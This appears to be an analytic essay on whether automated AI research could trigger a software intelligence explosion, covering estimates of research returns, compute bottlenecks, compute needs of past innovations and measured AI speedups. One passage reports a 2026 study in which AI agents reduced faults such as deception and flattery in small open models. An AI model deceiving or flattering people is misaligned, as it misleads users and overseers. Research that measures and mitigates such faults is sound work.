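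The uncertainty is just as large for language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated how quickly research inputs grew at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of spending. With software efficiency growing threefold a year:

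r = ln 3 / (0.67 × ln 3.7 + 0.33 × ln 2.3) ≈ 0.95

That is just below the threshold, but estimates of how fast training efficiency grows vary so much that r could be on either side. The same calculation gives r = 0.6 if efficiency doubles each year, 2.0 if it grows tenfold and 3.4 if it grows fiftyfold, and all three growth rates fall within Ho's 80% interval. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers instead, the entire 90% range for language models was above 1.

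Applying the equation to an explosion also requires a long extrapolation. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while in an explosion the number of AI researchers might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, which implies that a large enough group would make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time to run.

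### Large, rare steps

The equation treats progress as continuous, but much of the history of algorithms consists of large jumps. When software improves through many small gains, each one adds a little to the research effort and brings the next slightly closer. With rare breakthroughs, effort stays the same until one arrives and then rises all at once, so progress may stall for long periods even when r is well above 1.

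The theory of records suggests how long those stalls might be. Suppose AI researchers make independent attempts to improve their own software, and the quality of their ideas follows the Pareto distribution in Kortum's model. The chance that a new record multiplies efficiency by more than x is x^(−1/r). With r = 1.2, half of all new records would multiply efficiency by more than 2.3, and one in ten by more than 16. So in this model, r can be above 1 only if large jumps are common among the records.

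After each record, the median wait for the next one equals the total number of tries so far divided by the number of tries per year. A new record raises both, because it took many tries to find and it increases the number of AI researchers. With r = 1.2, the median wait gets shorter on average, but 45% of records still leave it longer than before. With r = 0.8 the waits tend to lengthen, but 44% of records shorten them. Two quick breakthroughs, or one long stall, would therefore be very weak evidence about whether an explosion was under way. (If each improvement builds on the last, as in the online refinements of integer multiplication, small steps could also produce a high r.)

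Stockfish's history shows how one jump can change the estimated chance of others. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the engine's efficiency jumped. When Erdil and colleagues tested their model on the last 20% of the data, they deliberately kept this jump in the data used for fitting, because models fitted without it gave jumps an extremely low probability. A forecaster in 2019 would also have underestimated the chance of a jump, because this one had not yet happened.

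*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and only occasionally 10 times. Nearly 13 of the small gains, compounded, would match one tenfold gain. If automated researchers were good at finding small improvements but no better than people at finding large ones, the historical rate of progress would be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

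AI may also speed up some parts of the software much more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls to 55% of what it was, and would fall only to 50% even if that process became free. Cunningham and colleagues use this kind of example to show how progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down, a pattern they call a growth spurt. A spurt could also end at a hard limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

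Human work could also limit the speed of research if automation were incomplete. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better software increases the AI labour each chip can provide and reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If people had to do a tenth of the work and nothing could replace it, unlimited AI labour could make research at most ten times faster. Reducing their share to a twentieth would raise the limit to twenty times. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a model in which fast enough automation overcomes such limits, but that model includes hardware as well as software.

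### The compute objection

Automated researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. The compute objection is that a company with a fixed number of chips couldn't make good use of an ever larger research staff, because it couldn't run enough experiments. Research effort would then rise more slowly than software efficiency, and r above 1 would no longer be enough for an explosion.

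Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. A high value means one input can easily replace the other.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
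|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research input above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below 0 |

The last condition means that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. In the middle case, if computing accounts for two-thirds of the input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, r must be above 3. Of the model estimates in the table of fields, only the one for satisfiability solvers is that high.

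Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model uses the total amount of computing. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so extra labour could easily make up for a shortage of computing. Their second model uses the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. Each such experiment needed more computing as those models grew, and the estimated elasticity was about zero. In that case, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

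The data aren't good enough to decide between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second model's result could be badly wrong.

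Even an elasticity below 1 leaves room for a large acceleration. A common formula for combining computing power K and labour L is

effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is negative if the inputs can't easily replace each other. If ρ is −0.2, K is 1 and L grows without limit, the second term disappears and effort approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Davidson works with this value of ρ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and concludes that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. At first, a year's progress would take about twelve days, although the pace would fall as improvements got harder to find.

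The formula may be too pessimistic. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude at AI companies, and under a strict version of the formula, the scarcer input should have almost halted progress. This argument is weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which may have changed much less.

### How much computing past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in the main training phase of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation reported in the paper that introduced each one. A quarter needed almost no training computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100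 chips, processors widely used for AI.

The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight older chips. A training run of 10^26 operations uses 2.5 million times as many. If discoveries that important need so little computing, a company with a fixed stock of hundreds of thousands of chips would seem to have plenty of chips for research.

However, the computing requirements are growing. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and a hundred such projects would use as much computing as one training run of 10^26. Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, so failed ideas, earlier work and later tests on larger models could add a great deal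 to these figures. But researchers with less computing might have made the same discoveries with fewer experiments.

Josephson, like Gundlach and colleagues, found that the most valuable innovations were scale-dependent. In experiments on a small version of GPT-2, three widely useful techniques together made training 3.5 times as efficient. Josephson estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale and suggests that innovations of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

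Josephson's findings are consistent with Barnett's. Google researchers could invent the Transformer on one machine, but nobody could measure its full advantage until much larger models existed. A million AI researchers with modest computing power might therefore produce many valuable ideas without knowing which ideas were valuable. Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the largest training runs have become rarer. Josephson accepts part of this but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s.

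Scale-dependent gains could limit an explosion in another way. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until T also grows. One reply is that researchers may have found so many methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed amount of hardware, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of improvement.

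Progress in 2026 partly supports that reply, since Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But those figures don't show how much computing Anthropic used for experiments, which matters more for this objection.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues also collect recent measurements of how much AI helps its own developers.

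| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity of technical workers, by their own estimate (May 2026) | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff, by their own estimate (April 2026) | about 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026, reported by Anthropic | about 8 times |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by internal AI coding tools, in the six months to July 2026 | 100 times |

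Few of these figures come close to measuring research progress. More code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. A 2025 randomised experiment by the evaluation group METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The trend since then is clearly upwards, but its size is uncertain.

To see whether the feedback is strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume r = 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each doubling of efficiency must then at least double research effort, so effort must rise by at least about 15% for each point on the index.

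Claude Opus 4.8, a model from 2026, scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start of that period and made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by the end, the gain was 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

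The result depends heavily on r. At 9% a point, r would have to be above about 1.8 to meet the condition. If software efficiency were growing tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research effort were growing threefold, r would be 2.1 and the condition would already hold. But if AI had made staff only twice as productive, r would have to be above 3.6. Current data therefore can't show with any confidence whether AI research is above the threshold.

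### From mathematics to AI research

The 2026 results in mathematics show that AI effort can produce many advances at once when answers can be checked and each attempt takes few resources. In OpenAI's October release, attempts took few resources and a computer could check many of the proofs.

Some AI research is similar. A program can time a new piece of code and check that it gives the same output. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve has already found improvements that reduced a language model's training time by 1%. Byrnes reports that a model about as good as GPT-2 can be trained for $73. At that price, 4,000 training runs would cost about $300,000, less than the lowest estimate for OpenAI's attempts at about 4,000 mathematical problems. But those runs would be too small to identify the next Transformer reliably, and a low loss doesn't show that a model will be useful as conclusively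 as a checked proof shows that a theorem is true.

Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his AI forecast during 2026. Early in the year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

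The most direct evidence for this view comes from experiments in which AI does research on AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked on ten measurable faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. AI can therefore do more than prove theorems, but the experiment had the same advantages as the mathematics, since the agents could measure their success and small models take little compute to test.

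AI has done less well at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it. Greater ability in mathematics had evidently not improved their judgement on this test. Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions was more favourable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a Claude model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

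Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI affects society. Cunningham and colleagues similarly allow in their model for a narrow acceleration, with rapid gains in coding, mathematics and the optimisation of algorithms but much slower gains elsewhere. The acceleration could still spread if, for example, AI found an algorithm that let models learn from far fewer examples.

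Ege Erdil, who helped produce the estimates of r, is more cautious than Patel. In a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The case for carry-over is strong for research that takes few resources to test, such as making code run faster or correcting a measurable fault in a small model. It is much weaker for choosing research directions and for finding methods that help only in very large models. If these two tasks can't be automated, they could limit the whole process even while AI produces hundreds of smaller improvements.

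Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper test of asking research managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
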